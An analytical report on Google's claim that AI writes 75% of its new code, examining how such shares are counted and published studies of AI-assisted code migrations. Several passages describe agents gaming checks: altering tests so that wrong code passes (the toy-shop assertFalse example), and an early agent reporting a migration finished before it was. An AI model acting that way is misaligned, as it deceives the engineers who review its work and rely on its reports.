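Pichai said that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", with engineers "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". Semafor explained this as engineers supervising teams of agents instead of prompting a model for each piece of code. "Shifting" implies that the change was unfinished, and the 75% presumably includes ordinary code completion. The method used above for the February figure gives a rough estimate of how much came from each. If completion still supplied 28.7% of the text that agents did not write, agents must have written about 65% of new code for the total to reach 75%. When the total was 50%, they would have written 30%. Completion's share would have fallen from 20% of new code to 10%.

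In an invented example of an ordinary task, users of a mapping app complain that it shows distances in miles even after they choose kilometers. Pichai did not describe such a task step by step.

The engineer assigns the bug to an agent, describes the correct behavior and perhaps sets a limit, such as leaving the navigation code alone. Much of the background can come from documents the company already has. In a demonstration later in the keynote, presenter Erica Chuong played a developer at a furniture retailer that needed a new web page. She gave an agent a ticket from Jira, a task-tracking program. The agent used the ticket, an earlier planning session, and the retailer's brand and coding guidelines.

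Before writing anything, the agent reads the existing code and makes a plan. It finds three places where the app formats distances, one of which ignores the user's setting. It proposes making all three call the same function and adding tests. The engineer may know that one of the three belongs to an old version of the app that has to stay as it is. Correcting the plan takes one sentence, but fixing the same misunderstanding after the code is written could take an hour of review and another round of edits.

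A single agent can write the fix for a bug this small, but Google has split larger jobs among several agents. Pichai said that engineers and agents working as planners, orchestrators and coders had finished a complex migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. He did not define the roles, but an orchestrator presumably assigns parts of the plan and tracks which parts depend on others. Each coder edits files and tries to build the program. If the build fails, the compiler's error message goes into the model's input and the model tries again, usually with no engineer watching.

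Then the agent tests its work. According to AIxploria's *75% of Google's New Code Is Now AI-Generated*, agents on Antigravity can use a browser as well as an editor and a command line, so in this example one could open the map, switch to kilometers and check the result. It would also run the project's tests. If an old test fails because it expects miles, the agent has to work out whether the test or the new code is wrong, and changing either can make the test pass. If the agent misread the task, it may also write new tests with the same mistake, and these will pass even though the code is wrong.

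Such loops work better when the goal is easy to measure. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave an example in an interview, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). An engineer gave a model the design for a complicated optimization and went to bed. The model wrote the code and detected that it was slow. It then used a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time, to improve the code over several rounds until it was fast. By morning it had finished work that the engineer had expected to take his team a week.

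When the tests pass, the agent presents its edits. The engineer reads them and requests changes in natural language, the agent makes the changes, and the company's usual approval rules apply. Chuong's demonstration showed neither tests nor code review. She looked at the agent's plan, had the page built and deployed, and declared the result perfect. Stage demonstrations have to be short, but review is the part of Pichai's sentence meant to reassure people.

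In the invented task, AI wrote every line of the submitted change, although a person spotted the problem with the old version and asked for revisions. An engineer using completion still types some of the code, but one using agents mostly writes instructions, which a count of code leaves out. Engineers who have switched entirely to agents will therefore have an AI share close to 100%, whether each task needs one sentence of guidance or fifty. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is one of them. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had written no code himself for more than two months.

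With agents, an engineer's output also comes to depend on how long it takes to assign and review work. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to assign a task, 5 to check the plan and 20 to review the result. An engineer who runs several agents in parallel can finish about 13 tasks in eight hours, however long each agent takes. If each review takes an hour, the engineer can finish only 6. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that human code review had become a new bottleneck as the company produced more code.

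### The tools, and the pressure to use them

TechSpot reported that Google's engineers were using the company's Gemini models to generate, reorganize and migrate code. Some could also use Claude Code, according to AIxploria. The second software example in Pichai's post was the Gemini app for macOS, which Google built with Antigravity. Both examples suit agents unusually well. A new app has little old code to break, and a migration consists of many similar edits that should leave the program's behavior unchanged, which tests can check. Neither example shows how well agents handled other kinds of work, such as adding a feature to a ten-year-old product.

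A month later, in his speech at Google's developer conference on 19 May, he said that the company's internal AI developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March (*I/O 2026*; Pichai, 2026). At that rate, usage doubled roughly every three or four weeks. He credited the growth to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released that day but had already been using internally, and to a new version of Antigravity.

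Tokens are a poor measure of code, because the count includes everything the models read, often many times over, but they do help to show what kind of tool people were using. With the 50,000 engineers assumed earlier, half a trillion tokens a day is 10 million per engineer. A completion request at Google can contain about 8,000 tokens, so that would be enough for 1,250 requests, which is conceivable for someone who types all day. Three trillion tokens a day would be enough for 7,500 requests per engineer, or about one every four seconds for eight hours. Completion can't plausibly explain that, but agents that read large parts of a code base can. Most of this growth probably came after 22 April, so the 75% figure may have been out of date within weeks.

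Some engineers may have used AI partly to be seen using it. MobileSyrup, citing Business Insider, wrote that some had specific AI goals that would count in their performance reviews. TechSpot also reported a link to reviews "in some cases" and said that Google was promoting AI tools beyond engineering. Engineers with such a goal have a reason to give an agent a two-line fix they could have typed faster themselves. This would hardly affect a share measured in lines, but it could noticeably raise one measured in changes. A share measured in lines is more sensitive to padding, because an agent that fixes a bug may add three helper functions and forty lines of tests, and an engineer under pressure to use AI has less reason to cut them.

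### What Google did not disclose

Pichai did not say what period the 75% covers, what "all new code" includes, or whether Google counts characters, lines or changes. He also did not say whether migrations count or how Google treats edits made by older automatic tools.

Pichai's figures probably don't use the formula that Google's researchers published in June 2024, which leaves out pasted text. Under that formula, completion alone had reached 70.6% by March 2025, so a share of 50% that autumn would have been a steep fall while the tools were improving. Pichai's series must therefore use a broader denominator, unless Google changed its method between the autumn and April, in which case part of the jump from 50% to 75% would come from the new method.

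Invented numbers show how much the missing details could matter. Suppose the 75% is a share of lines, and a third of the AI-generated lines, or 25 of every 100 new lines, come from migrations. Excluding migrations would lower the share to 50/75, or 67%. Edits by rule-based scripts could matter more. Suppose Google leaves them out of the 75%, and scripts add 50 lines for every 100 that engineers and AI models write. Including the scripts' lines would raise the share to 125/150, or 83%, if Google counted them as AI-generated, and lower it to 75/150, or 50%, if it didn't.

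Something similar happened at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in autumn 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code there, then qualified this as true "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the code base across the whole company. The share was probably closer to 90% with all useful code included, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. The estimate is inexact because it relied partly on private conversations with employees, but the gap between the two counts is large.

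Anthropic has since published a definition of its own figure. The figure for May 2026, more than 80%, is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude, its AI model. Anthropic considers this conservative because the attribution has gaps and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no person wrote either. A similar footnote from Google would clear up most of the questions about its 75% figure.

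### What a rise from 25% to 75% says about output

Even a perfectly defined share would not determine how much code Google writes. In the first case, *H*, all the text that AI did not write, stays constant. AI then writes *H*/3 at a share of 25%, *H* at 50%, and 3*H* at 75%. The total would rise from 4*H*/3 to 4*H*, so Google would produce three times as much code as in October 2024, and AI would produce nine times as much.

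If the total instead stays constant, AI's text only triples, and text from other sources falls by two thirds, from 75% of the total to 25%. Any combination in between is also possible. If other text changes by a factor *h* and the total by a factor *q*, a rise in AI's share from 25% to 75% requires *q* = 3*h*, which isn't enough to determine either factor.

| Total new text, against October 2024 | Text not from AI | Text from AI |
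|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | a third as much | 3 times as much |
| 1.5 times | half as much | 4.5 times as much |
| 2 times | two thirds as much | 6 times as much |
| 3 times | unchanged | 9 times as much |

Pichai's 75% figure is consistent with all four rows. In the top row, engineers write far less code and may be free to do other work, while in the bottom row they have to review and maintain three times as much new code.

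Even the top row doesn't necessarily mean that engineers type less, because much of what is called "human-written code" was copied. In March 2025, pastes made up 59 of every 71 characters that did not come from completion. If agents now make the edits that engineers used to make by copying and adapting old code, pasting could fall sharply while typing continues as before. Removing the pastes alone would cut *H* by 83%, more than the top row requires.

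A figure for the volume of code would settle which row is right, and Anthropic has published one. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the rest was 1.6 times an engineer's total daily output in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, the rest was 0.8 times that output. Claude had written very little of the 2024 code, so its lines seem mostly to have added to what people were already producing. Anthropic is therefore closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

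An increase in code can overstate the increase in work done. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll, 130 members of its research teams gave a median estimate that AI let them produce four times as much, which the company thinks was still somewhat high. Redwood Research guessed that engineers with an AI share of 90% would be less than twice as productive as without AI, since AI makes it easy to write code of very little value. The velocity formula in the previous section gives a gain of 29% for a share of 75%, if coding takes 30% of engineers' time and AI's part of it takes them no time. A share of 100% would give only 43%. The real ceiling may be higher, because agents that also test and debug take over more of the job than typing.

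### The shares other companies have stated

Companies' figures are too different to rank, though AIxploria called Google's rise from 25% to 75% the steepest in the industry. Brockman said on 30 April 2026 that during December coding tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code", but he was advising startup founders and did not say in that passage that he meant OpenAI's own code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reported it as OpenAI's share, but noted that it could mean either 80% of the lines or some involvement of AI in 80% of the work. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 is a share of merged lines, while its earlier "70–90%", in *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, was for code written "with Claude Code assistance". Nadella's "maybe 20%, 30%" of April 2025, quoted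 in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code*, covers old code as well as new. Meta's best-known number is a target for 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to Claw Times (2026), though AIxploria says that this applied only to select teams. If everyone wrote the same amount, a group could meet this target with an overall share of just 49%. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reported that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, has also said that output per engineer rose 30% from the start of 2025, but this measures output rather than AI's share of code.

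### How far to believe the 75%

A share of roughly 75% is credible. Anthropic, which has explained how it counts, reports a higher share, and the token figures suggest that Google's engineers were using agents on a very large scale by May. The average outside Google was also already fairly high. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cited a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Those self-estimates use a broad definition, but it would not be surprising if a company that builds its own models and presses its engineers to use them was well above the average a few months later.

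AI's share would also still be large under some less favorable assumptions. If the figure is a share of lines, AI-written migrations would have to make up half of all new code at Google to bring AI's share of the rest down to 50%. That isn't impossible, given how much code automatic tools were already submitting in 2015, but "new code" would be a strange name for it. The worst plausible case is probably that Google counts AI's bulk edits in full and leaves out those made by its scripts.

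The rise from 50% to 75% is less reliable than the 75% figure itself. It depends on two rounded numbers from different speakers, and the wording shifted from code "generated by AI" to code "written by agents" and back. Part of the rise could have come from counting more kinds of code as AI-generated, from a few large migrations, or from agents writing longer code than necessary. Semafor called Pichai's claims about time, such as the sixfold speedup, nearly impossible to fact-check, and the share is just as hard to check.

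The Next Web observed that OpenAI justifies its spending on computing partly with claims about AI coding. Pichai was in a similar position, since he mentioned Alphabet's planned capital spending in the same speech as the 75% figure. When a company has several defensible ways to count AI-generated code, its executives have little reason to choose one that makes its AI look less useful. This is no reason to think Pichai made the figure up, which would be a legal risk for the chief executive of a listed company.

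The share also becomes less informative as it rises. Going from 75% to 90% would triple the ratio of AI-written code to other code, just as going from 50% to 75% did, yet it would look like a smaller step. Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google* that by October 2026 Pichai himself was saying the percentage had lost its relevance at Google.

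## Google's earlier AI-assisted migrations and their results

Google's engineers have published detailed results from several AI-assisted migrations. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) lists four, then describes the TensorFlow-to-JAX migration for which Pichai cited a sixfold speedup. In those four, Google moved identifiers from 32 to 64 bits, tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, date and time code from Joda-Time to java.time, and server software from x86 to Arm processors.

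### Why migrations suit AI

Code needs constant maintenance because it depends on libraries, compilers, data formats and processors that keep changing. An infrastructure team at Google may have to replace hundreds of thousands of references to an outdated function, as Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering. Leaving the old function in place also adds work, because engineers copy existing code and so spread the old pattern. A single product team gains little from any one migration, so Google usually gives the whole job to the team that owns the system in question, which already knows the common mistakes.

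Wright's rule of thumb is that above 500 edits, an engineer is better off learning the company's rewriting tools than editing by hand. Nikolov and Taneja wrote in *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (2024) that these tools, which follow fixed rules, work well on uniform changes with few edge cases but run into limits when an edit alters an interface that other components use, or when the tests must also change. Whoever writes a fixed rule has to foresee every way thousands of engineers might have written the same thing, whereas a language model can adapt an English description to the code at hand.

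The model will get some files wrong, but a migration normally leaves the program's behavior unchanged, so the existing tests can catch many of the mistakes. A new feature has no such tests until someone writes them. Wright argues that thorough testing lets engineers safely change even very old and complex code. But tests only catch the kinds of errors someone thought to check for, and the identifier migration shows how easily an error can go undetected.

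### From 32-bit to 64-bit identifiers

Google Ads has more than 500 million lines of code and gives a numeric ID to every user, merchant and advertising campaign. Its engineers originally stored many of these IDs as 32-bit integers. One bit holds the sign, so the largest value is 2,147,483,647. Adding one to that typically produces a negative number, which could cause outages. A 64-bit integer can hold values up to about 9.2 quintillion.

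Changing an identifier's definition means editing one word, but the hard part is dealing with the tens of thousands of places that use these identifiers, often as plain integers that a text search can't distinguish from other numbers. Nikolov and colleagues report that Google expected the full job to take hundreds of engineer-years by hand. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had already migrated one identifier manually, which took around two years.

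Ziftci and colleagues explain the problem with a toy shop. In this simplified variant in the language Java, the shop gives its newer toys negative identifiers:

```java
// Before
int id = toy.getToyId();
boolean isNew(Toy toy) { return toy.getToyId() >>> 31 != 0; }
assertFalse(isNew(toyWithId(12)));            // a test

// After
long id = toy.getToyId();
boolean isNew(Toy toy) { return toy.getToyId() >>> 63 != 0; }
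assertFalse(isNew(toyWithId(10000000012L)));  // a test
```

In Java an `int` has 32 bits and a `long` has 64. Once `getToyId` returns a `long`, the first line no longer compiles. The second line is more dangerous because it still compiles if nobody updates it. It shifts the number 31 places to the right to leave only the sign bit, but a 64-bit number needs a shift of 63. If the 31 stays, the program treats every toy with an identifier above 2,147,483,647 as new. The old test, which uses identifier 12, passes either way, so only the test with a large identifier catches the mistake.

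To find the code that needs changing, an engineer chooses an identifier, and the system looks it up in Kythe, an index of how the parts of Google's code refer to one another. The system collects the direct references, then the references to those, up to five steps away. This list deliberately includes too many locations, and simple rules then sort them. For example, a test value that fits into 32 bits certainly needs changing, while a line that only opens a function doesn't. If the rules can't decide but the line uses the identifier, the system still passes it to the model. Engineers investigate the remaining locations and record their decisions for the next run.

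The model that edits the code is a version of Gemini that Google fine-tuned on its own code, but not for this migration. It receives the whole file, a note on each suspicious line, and a few sentences of instructions to make the identifier a `long`, fix the references to it, and use test values above ten billion. The model may also edit lines without a note. In one example, the system suggested three lines of a test, and the model instead changed the earlier line that set the number all three used. In another, it changed an identifier in a test and the matching number inside a database query stored as ordinary text. The system makes three attempts at each file and picks one of the successful ones at random.

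**Filtering.** The system starts with the checks that take the least computing time. It discards an edit if the model returned no usable answer, changed only the spacing, or produced code that Java's grammar doesn't allow. It then asks the model whether the change was necessary, and discards the edit if not. If the edit passes these checks, the system builds the program and runs the tests, which takes far more computing time. If a build or test fails, the toolkit that Nikolov and colleagues describe can also send the failure back to the model with the error message for another try.

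**Reviewing and submitting.** An engineer edits the files that fail the checks by hand. The engineer also inspects the successful edits, corrects them where needed and sends the change to the code's owners for approval. The system runs again every night and updates the list of what remains. For the two largest identifiers, Google released the changes to production slowly in case they caused problems in other systems, and the tool did not help with that.

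The final inspection matters because the same model edits both the code and its tests. In the toy shop, the model could leave the 31 in place and change `assertFalse` to `assertTrue`, and the tests would pass.

### What the identifier study measured

Over twelve months, three developers used the system to migrate 39 identifiers. They submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, measured in characters. The changes went to reviewers in 149 teams, 306 people in all, which was too many for Google to leave each team to organize its own part.

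Ziftci and colleagues credit the model with 74.45% of the changes and 69.46% of the edits. Their data allow a third count as well:

| What counts as the model's work | Amount | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes that no developer edited | 214 of 595 | 35.97% |
| Changes that the model drafted, whether or not a developer edited them | 443 of 595 | 74.45% |
| Character edits | 64,996 of 93,574 | 69.46% |

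The 74.45% figure counts a change as the model's even if a developer rewrote part of it, which happened in 229 cases. The 69.46% figure counts only the model's part of such changes. It also weights long changes more heavily than short ones, so the two figures would differ even if the developers had never corrected anything.

The study counts the edits from the original file to the model's draft, then from the draft to the submitted version. If the model makes 100 edits and a developer undoes 40 of them, the study credits the model with 100 edits and the developer with 40, although only 60 reach the code base. The count also reflects how much text changes, regardless of how much thought that takes. In the toy shop, replacing 31 with 63 counts as two edits, although it is the only change that requires understanding the code, while replacing 12 with 10000000012L counts as ten.

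Nikolov and colleagues report a higher figure for the identifier work, with AI alone writing 80% of the submitted modifications. They compared first drafts with submitted versions, and their figure may cover a different set of changes. AI's share of essentially the same project was 36%, 69%, 74% or 80%, depending on the method.

People did the rest of the work, for fairly ordinary reasons. Some files were too long for the model's input, a problem that later versions of Gemini eased by accepting longer inputs. The model had seen too little code in Dart, one of Google's languages, to edit it well. Sometimes it only reformatted a file or added pointless comments. Some tests were already failing before the migration, so the system rejected good edits until the owners had fixed those tests, and a better model wouldn't have changed that. Other tests compared a program's output with a stored copy,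 which the system couldn't update.

### How much weight the 50% estimate bears

The three developers estimated that the system halved the total time a migration took, compared with their earlier attempts. Nobody timed the work, and the developers had some stake in the system's success because they had given feedback during its development. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses but note that the estimate roughly agrees with the model's share of changes and edits.

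That agreement is weak support. Even if the model did 69% of the editing and this took developers no time, halving the total time would require editing to make up 72% of a manual migration, leaving 28% for finding the code, testing it, getting approval and releasing it. Part of the saving probably came from the better search and the automatic checks, most of which don't need a language model. The study had no comparison group that could separate these effects.

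The 2024 article by Nikolov and Taneja and the January 2025 report also give the 50% figure, but all three publications describe the same project, so they aren't independent evidence for it. The figure also matches Google's threshold for success. Nikolov and colleagues define that threshold in one place as a 50% faster completion rate and in another as 50% less time. These are different targets, because work done at a 50% faster rate still takes two thirds of the original time.

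The estimate still supports the claim that the system saved a lot of time, because these developers knew what the manual work was like and a large improvement over two years of it is easy to notice. But it is hardly precise enough to distinguish a saving of 50% from one of 35% or 60%.

### JUnit and Joda-Time

Some Google teams still had thousands of test files that used version 3 of JUnit, a Java testing library, and engineers kept copying from them. Converting one file is easy for a person, but the files had too many special cases for a fixed script to handle. Nikolov and colleagues gave the model roughly the rules a person would follow, such as removing the old base class and marking each test method with `@Test`. In three months the team migrated 5,359 files and modified more than 149,000 lines.

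About 87% of the code the model generated went into the code base unchanged. The 69% in the identifier study is instead the model's share of all edits, so the higher number here doesn't mean that the model did more of the job. The team built and ran the converted tests, but this was a weaker check than usual because a test that has accidentally stopped checking anything will still pass.

Java's standard `java.time` package has replaced Joda-Time, an older library for dates and times. Many Joda-Time types have direct equivalents in `java.time`, but `Interval`, a period with a fixed start and end, has none. The engineers chose to replace it with a general-purpose range of two instants, which the model had to write so that it included the start and excluded the end. Types like `Interval` often appear in the interfaces between components, so changing one file can require changes in hundreds of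 others.

The team used Kythe to group the files that depended on one another and gave the model each group in a single request, so that it could edit them consistently. Where a migrated component interacted with one that still used Joda-Time, the model inserted functions to convert between the two. Nikolov and colleagues report that this saved about 89% of the time for small groups of files, an estimate technical leads made by comparing a set of AI-generated changes with their experience of doing the work by hand.

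The 89% saving applies only to the easiest part of an unfinished migration, so it doesn't measure the speedup of the whole project. Taken literally, it makes that part of the work nine times as fast, which is more than the sixfold speedup Pichai announced. Very large groups still required engineers to plan the order of the changes and coordinate with reviewers, and the search missed some connections between components.

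The team also used the model to remove switches left over from finished experiments and the code that depended on them. It deleted the dead code well but struggled with tests that combined several switches, which are hard for people too. Nikolov and colleagues give no success rate for this work. They say letting the model plan a migration was often unnecessary and complicated the system, so they fixed the sequence of steps in advance. Fifteen months later, Pichai credited agents that planned and coordinated the work themselves.

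### From x86 to Arm

Most of Google's servers used x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. Google also wanted to run its software on Arm processors, including its own Axion chips. Arm processors use a different machine language, so Google's engineers had to compile each program for both types and make sure it behaved the same on both.

Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, examined 38,156 changes from Google's x86-to-Arm migration and found very little of the trouble they had expected with low-level code that relied on the details of x86. A Gemini model sorted the changes into categories. About 84% concerned build and configuration files, and a typical one was a single line that set the release system to produce an Arm version. Adapting the programs' own code accounted for only 1% of the changes and less than 4% of the lines.

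Most of the automation in these changes came from fixed scripts. Rosie, the tool that splits large edits into small changes, handled 31,984 of the changes (84%) but only 14% of the roughly 700,000 modified lines. Line counts were also misleading here, because 19 trivial changes, such as deleting an unneeded tool, made up 32% of all the lines.

Google built an AI agent called CogniPort to fix the failures that scripts couldn't handle. One loop checks the state of the code and calls either a build fixer or a test fixer. The fixer keeps editing until the build or test passes, unless it gives up or reaches its step limit first.

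To evaluate CogniPort, Christopher and colleagues took 245 past changes, undid each one and asked the agent to repair the resulting failure. It succeeded in 30% of cases. They call this result "directional" because a wrong repair can pass the tests and later changes may have made some failures easier to fix. They also chose changes they could undo cleanly, and these may not be typical.

In a December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025), Google reported that the success rate on its evaluation set had risen to 73.5% after the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with a combination of Gemini 3.1 Pro and a fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash. Over roughly the same period, the number of software packages that could run on Arm doubled from 30,000 to 60,000, and these packages used around 75% of Google's server computing time. The doubling may have had little to do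 with the higher success rate, because scripts were already doing most of the migrating in 2025.

Once a package had an Arm version, another automatic system gradually moved it onto Arm servers and removed it if it crashed or slowed down. In one large group of applications, Google rolled back 1.8% early on and less than 0.8% in the final phase.

### Review and release as the bottleneck

In the JUnit migration, the model produced changes faster than engineers could review them, so the team limited the number it sent out each week. Less careful review would be one remedy, and Wright says that code owners at Google often gave large-scale changes only a cursory look because they trusted the infrastructure teams. But that trust developed when fixed scripts made the changes, whereas in the identifier migration engineers had to undo at least some of the model's edits in most cases.

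Another remedy is to ask fewer people to approve each change. In the Arm migration, the owners of about 5% of the first 300 packages refused the change. Among the next 600 or so, the rate fell to 0.6% as owners came to trust the automation and the team chose its targets more carefully. After that, a single approval covered the whole company. A single approval works for a one-line setting that is easy to reverse, but it would be reckless for an edit like the one in the toy shop.

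The financial data company Bloomberg had a harder time getting changes accepted. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two migrations in which AI helped produce 2,333 proposed changes between January and April 2026. By the end of June, the teams that owned the code had accepted 729, or 31%. Most of the others had received no decision. Google's studies mainly describe changes that engineers submitted, so they offer no comparable figure for proposals that were not accepted.

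Bloomberg's teams accepted 34.2% of the proposals in a migration of C++ projects to a new build system, but only 10.5% in a migration that changed how Python programs were packaged. The migration software could compile the C++ projects and run their tests before sending a proposal. In the Python migration, a wrong choice might show up only when the owners ran the program in production, so they had to do the laborious checking themselves. The Python projects also varied more, so a fix for one seldom helped with the next. The acceptance rate doesn't count migrations that owners later completed on their own, which happened in 34 of the 51 Python projects whose owners had rejected the proposal.

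## The TensorFlow-to-JAX migration: what "six times faster" measured

According to the transcript of *Google Cloud Next '26 Opening Keynote*, Pichai said that Google "completed the migration 6x faster than we could have a year ago". Rogers and Ranganathan explained on 6 May 2026 that this migration moved machine-learning models from one software framework, TensorFlow, to another, JAX.

*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had described the system in March. Nikolov was also the first author of the January 2025 report on Google's earlier migrations. The new paper gives times for two models. With the agents' help, an expert migrated one 8 times faster than by hand and the other 6.4 times faster.

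### Why the translation is hard

TensorFlow and JAX are Google software libraries for building and training neural networks. A programmer describes a model's layers, and the library computes the model's outputs and the derivatives that training requires. TensorFlow predates the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. JAX is better suited to TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and most of the company's AI work now uses JAX. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) lists Anthropic, xAI and Apple among the library's other users.

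Google still has thousands of TensorFlow models to migrate, and Nikolov and colleagues expect that migrating them by hand would take experts hundreds of years of work. But the migration can't have contributed much to the 75%, because it involves little code by Google's standards. If there are 3,000 models of 5,000 lines each, a typical size among those the team tested, migrating them all would add 15 million lines, about as many as Google's engineers changed in one week of 2014.

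The two frameworks differ most in where a model keeps data that changes. A TensorFlow layer is an object that stores its own numbers and can update them when it runs. JAX works with pure functions, which compute an output from their inputs and change nothing else. A JAX function must therefore take any number that has to change as an input and return the updated value as an output.

Nikolov and colleagues illustrate this with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales each feature to a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. TensorFlow programmers usually define such layers through an interface called Keras. According to its manual page, Keras' *BatchNormalization layer*, the layer turns an input *x* into

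*y* = γ(*x* − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the current batch, the group of examples the model is processing. The model learns γ and β, while ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, the model may have to handle a single example, which has no meaningful batch average. During training, the layer therefore keeps moving averages of μ and σ² to use later. Each update combines 99% of the old average with 1% of the new batch's value.

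In TensorFlow the layer updates its moving averages without any instruction from the programmer. In Flax, the JAX library that Google chose for these models, the programmer has to pass the averages in, mark them as changeable and save the new ones, as the guide Flax's *Batch normalization* explains. In simplified form:

```python
# TensorFlow: the layer stores and updates its own averages
x = self.bn(x, training=True)

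# JAX with Flax: the averages go in and come out
out, new = model.apply({'params': weights, 'batch_stats': averages},
                       x, train=True, mutable=['batch_stats'])
averages = new['batch_stats']
```

If the last line is missing, the program still runs, and training looks normal because it uses each batch's own mean and variance. But the stored averages stay at their starting values, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a feature with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with γ at 1 and β at 0, a value of 60 comes out as 1 during training. When the model is in use, it comes out as 60, far outside the range the later layers were trained on.

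Replacing each function with its namesake can also produce code that runs but computes the wrong numbers, because the default settings differ. If the programmer does not set ε, Keras uses 0.001 and Flax uses 0.00001. For a feature with a variance of 1, this difference changes the output by only 0.05%. For one with a variance of 0.001, a value 0.03 above the mean becomes 0.67 in Keras and 0.94 in Flax. The next step in the example, a function called leaky ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by 0.3 in Keras and 0.01 in JAX by default.

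Nikolov and colleagues' own example contains a mistake of this kind. The TensorFlow version penalizes large weights in one layer to help prevent overfitting. The penalty is a constant times the sum of the squared weights, according to Keras' *Layer weight regularizers*. The JAX version halves that sum and applies the penalty to every parameter in the model, so the two would not train identically. The code is only an illustration, but several experts missed the mistake in a paper about this very problem.

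Production models bring further difficulties. Many use custom operations, written almost at the level of the hardware, that have no counterpart in JAX. Their data-loading and training scripts also depend on the framework. The new code has to follow Google's style rules and reuse its existing libraries.

### Planner, orchestrator and coder

In early trials, an agent working alone used functions that did not exist, mixed coding styles and often produced code that did not build. On complex models it lost track of the work or reported the job finished before it was. Nikolov and colleagues responded by writing instructions for the agents, called playbooks, and dividing the work among three types of agent.

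A playbook is a text file that becomes part of an agent's prompt. One explains how to work in Google's repository, and another covers coding style. A third, which Gemini compiled from the official documentation, lists differences between the frameworks, such as default settings. The most specific playbook covers the conventions and preferred libraries of YouTube's models. To write it, the team used two YouTube models that engineers had already migrated by hand, one moderately complex and one extremely complex. An agent matched the blocks of old and new code that did the same job, such as calculating the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce). A language model then summarized the general rules under an engineer's supervision.

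Planning starts with Kythe, a cross-reference index that Google also used in the identifier migration. Kythe uses data from the compiler to find the code that a model's main file depends on, so the search is fast and involves no guessing. The planner, a language model, reads the main file and its direct dependencies, drafts a plan and lists the other files it needs to fill the gaps. The system then adds those files to the prompt and runs the planner again.

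In the plan, each part is migrated after the parts it depends on, so the code should build after every step. In an example plan that Nikolov and colleagues print, step 1 creates a directory with an empty build file, and step 7 converts a layer called `FeatureSelection`. Each step lists the old and new files, the steps it depends on, and a completion condition, such as that the new file contains a `FeatureSelection` module. A step should add at most a few hundred lines.

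The **orchestrator** groups related steps, chooses the playbooks each group requires and hands the groups to a coder one at a time. It writes no code itself. If the coder can't get the code to build, the orchestrator decides whether to retry, skip the group or stop.

The coder works in a coding agent's usual loop until its assignment is complete. Each assignment goes to a new coder, so every coder leaves a short summary of what it changed and found, such as a library missing from the build file. The next coder receives all the earlier summaries. A shared set of files, called the memory bank, holds these summaries along with the plan and the playbooks used at each step. The memory bank also lets a long migration resume after an interruption.

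When a coder reports that it is finished, the system automatically sends one more prompt asking it to check its work against the assignment. Nikolov and colleagues write that this "effectively eliminates missed steps", but in their quality test, the full system still left out more than a third of the required elements in the two largest models. A coder can only compare its work with the assignment it received, so it won't notice anything the planner left out. It may also misjudge its own code.

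### The quality test

The team first tested the system on 32 open-source models, mostly small ones. With Gemini 3 Pro, all four configurations they compared did about equally well on these models, so the team could no longer use them to tell whether a change to the system helped. They then tested it on six YouTube models that had not been used to write the playbooks. The smallest had about 900 lines of code, including dependencies. The largest had almost 16,000 lines, about 250 layers and about 400 metrics, the statistics engineers use to judge a model.

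For each of the six, the team wrote a framework-independent checklist of what a migrated version must contain. One item in their sample checklist is "User embeddings are L2 normalized", meaning that the list of numbers representing each user is scaled to length 1. A separate Gemini 3 Pro agent then checked the JAX code for each item. It had no access to the TensorFlow original, so it couldn't just compare the two texts. The score is the fraction of items it found.

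Each configuration migrated each model more than ten times, for a total of more than 240 migrations:

| Model | Lines, with dependencies | Plain single agent | Single agent, all playbooks | Three agent types, no YouTube playbook | Full system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| small_1 | about 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| small_2 | about 900 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| medium_1 | about 3,200 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
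| medium_2 | about 5,300 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| large_1 | about 15,700 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| large_2 | about 11,900 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
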